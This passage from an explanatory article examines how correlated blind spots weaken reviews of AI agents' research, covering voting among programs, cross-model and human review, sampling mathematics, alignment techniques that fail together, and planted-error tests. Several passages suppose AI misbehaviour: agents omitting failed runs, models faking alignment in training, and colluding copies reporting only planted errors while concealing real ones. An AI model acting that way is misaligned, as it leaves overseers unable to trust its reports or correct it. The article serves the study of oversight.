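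Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. The specification asked for the smallest circle containing three points, but the programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Agents from different developers made this mistake in all three languages. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, and OpenAI's Codex was the only agent system that wrote none of the faulty ones. Ron and colleagues could tell which programs were faulty because they had a trusted reference program.

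They also tried every possible group of three programs. On average, voting reduced failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. But the worst groups still failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a mistake that most of the programs in a group make. These results come from a single task, with one program for each combination of agent, model and language.

### Models from other developers

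Using another developer's model removes errors that come from one set of weights or one company's training, but not those that come from public training text, similar training methods, or difficulties in the problem itself. Earlier comparisons found that accurate models from different developers make similar mistakes on exams. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite tendency in code, where stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. But when they inspected the programs by hand, they often traced failures on different tests to the same underlying fault.

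Other models catch some of what one model misses. In Litvak's test, the best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the 100 errors. All the general-purpose models together found 91, and two commercial review tools brought the total to 93. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently at their individual rates, together they would almost certainly have found all 100.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no reviewer asked about it. This suggests that reviewers could also miss omissions in the 10,000 plots, because a plot that leaves out failed runs contains nothing that looks wrong.

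A better second reviewer can easily be mistaken for a more independent one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reused the earlier 150 errors, which were in work apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability. A smaller model from another developer did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The evidence is also weak because Song is the only author, the records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output, and he had to exclude one run because he couldn't establish where its results came from.

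A panel that only votes can provide far fewer independent checks than its size suggests. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges from seven families that was worth about two independent votes. This corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44 under the formula for the effective number.

### Human experts and random samples

Human experts don't share the copies' weights or training, but they draw on much of the same published literature and usually see only the evidence that agents have chosen to report.

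*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), from Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago, found that human reviewers and a pool of AI reviewers criticised largely different paragraphs. This suggests that they could complement each other, although some of those criticisms may be wrong. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that human peer review catches fewer errors than people commonly assume, and that reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly.

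Since experts can't read everything, they have to work from samples. If a fraction q of the work contains an error, the probability that a random sample of m pieces contains no example of it is

(1 − q)^m

If an error appears in 1% of the work, a random sample of 300 pieces will miss it about 5% of the time. That chance is almost the same whether the fleet has produced 10,000 pieces or a million, so the number of experts needn't grow with the fleet. The sample has to be random because agents that choose what people see could leave out the cases that matter.

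The formula also assumes that experts recognise the error when they see it. If they recognise it only a fraction s of the time, the probability that they find nothing is (1 − q · s)^m. The table keeps q at 1%.

| Chance that an expert recognises the error | Chance that 300 samples reveal nothing | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | about 300 |
| 30% | 41% | about 1,000 |
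| 0% | 100% | no number is enough |

In the last case, the error can go unnoticed even if every piece of research contains it. Experts could read all 10,000 plots and approve each one if they share the agents' assumption that a spike in the loss is a technical fault, or if training has left the agents with only the errors that human raters overlook.

Sampling is also a poor way to rule out very rare errors. To be 95% confident that an error affects fewer than one piece in a million, experts would need to check about three million samples without finding it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that tests can't establish such low failure rates for software on which lives depend, or show that separately written programs fail independently at those rates.

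### Measurement

Some checks replace a reviewer's judgement with a measurement. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with errors planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. A Claude Code agent that wrote and ran short programs to check the numbers caught 91.1% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, more than any other reviewer. Two open models specially trained to review machine-learning papers caught fewer than 3% of the errors in either field.

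Running a program prevents mistakes in mental arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide what to calculate. An agent that thinks it is right to drop failed runs has no reason to write a program that looks for missing runs. A company could instead require a fixed check that compares the number of runs in the server's records with the number in the plot. If 20 runs were launched and 17 were plotted, the check would flag the difference even if the agent saw nothing wrong with it.

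A check like this works even if all the copies share the blind spot, as long as someone anticipated the omission and agents can't alter the records. But it can't show whether the experiment was a good test of honesty. For that reason, the Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends combining automatic rules with human review and models that have meaningfully different training. It also advises companies to be suspicious of unanimous agreement on unclear or unfamiliar questions.

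### Whether layers of safeguards fail together

Alignment techniques may also share weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) ask how often several techniques would fail together. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together.

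Dung and Mai examined seven techniques. Three train models on feedback, which comes from people in RLHF, from another AI in RLAIF, and from a weaker model in weak-to-strong generalisation. Debate has models argue before a judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and developers use the combined result to train a stronger one.

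They then judged which of these might fail under each of seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate unclear |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
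| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave widely | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have nearly the same weaknesses, so using two of them together gives much less protection than two independent techniques would. They are also the easiest to add to current training. Debate and representation engineering share only the weakness in the last row of the table, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them.

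The table records their judgements, which they call exploratory, and contains no experimental results or probabilities. Some entries are debatable. For example, they say in the discussion that deception and collusion might also defeat iterated amplification, but in the table they mark it as safe from both. The analysis is most useful for choosing what to test, since a technique that often fails may still be worth adding if it works when the others don't.

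### What independent checks cost

Having several models review a paper is cheap. Based on the prices Litvak reports, running all nine set-ups of general-purpose models cost about $2 per paper in total. The commercial tool Refine.ink cost about $50 per paper. It found fewer errors than the best of these set-ups, but it found the most errors that other systems had missed.

Reading the reviews takes much more work. The nine set-ups made about 3,200 comments on the ten papers. Many were probably duplicates, and Litvak didn't measure how many were wrong. At two minutes a comment, an expert would need almost 11 hours to go through one paper's comments.

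*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) points out that writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, and that language models have greatly reduced that cost. A company can now afford five versions of an experiment, but if their results differ, someone still has to work out which is right.

Human review limits how much time automation can save. Suppose a project takes people eight days of research and two days of review. If agents do the research ten times faster and people still do the review, the project takes 2.8 days instead of ten, which is 3.6 times as fast. If the reviewers spend four days because they want to repeat the main experiments, the project is only about twice as fast. A company can keep more of the speedup by saving slow reviews for decisions that are hard to reverse and letting other research continue during those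 reviews.

The company that adds these checks pays for them and may fall behind competitors that don't, while other people would bear much of the harm from releasing a dangerous model. It therefore has a reason to pay for less independent checking than would be best for everyone. Dung and Mai call the cost of making a system safe a "safety tax", and suggest that publicly funded projects could more easily afford techniques with a high tax.

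### Measuring a blind spot with planted errors

A company can plant errors, as Bowkis and his co-authors suggest, to look for a blind spot its reviewers share before it relies on them. Suppose people hide 100 errors in some work, and 20 copies review it separately.

Suppose 20 copies each review the same work, which contains 100 errors. If each copy has an independent 30% chance of catching each error, about six copies will catch a typical error, and probably no error will escape all 20. If instead no copy can see 40 of the errors, but each has a 50% chance of catching any of the other 60, about ten copies will catch each of those 60. The copies catch 30% of the errors on average in both cases, but counting how many copies catch each error distinguishes the two.

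The company can then give the missed errors to another model or to human experts. The most useful figure is the share of these errors that the new reviewer catches, because a reviewer with a high overall score may catch only errors that the copies already catch. In Litvak's test, the other general-purpose models caught 20 of the 29 errors that the best model had missed.

The results depend heavily on which errors people plant. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly everything, so he made the errors subtler and began deleting information. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested for a different kind of error in 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. It reports that its own system caught 27% of them and that three others caught 15% to 21%. In some cases, its system had recorded the error in its working log but left it out of the final review. A company should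 therefore score the report that its decision-makers will read, and keep the logs to find out where the system dropped an error.

Language models can also plant the errors, which makes large tests practical. *FLAWS* (2025) used them to create 713 examples in which an error undermines a key claim of a peer-reviewed paper. But a model may be unable to invent the kinds of error it fails to notice, so people or a different model should plant at least some of the errors. The company should also add real mistakes that its researchers took a long time to discover. For instance, it could restore the original files and see whether new copies notice the missing runs.

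Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the undiscovered errors in real research, so reviewers could score well and still have a large blind spot. A company would also need new errors for each generation of models, since published ones may end up in training data. And the test may not detect collusion, because colluding copies could report every planted error they recognise as a test and keep quiet about the real ones.
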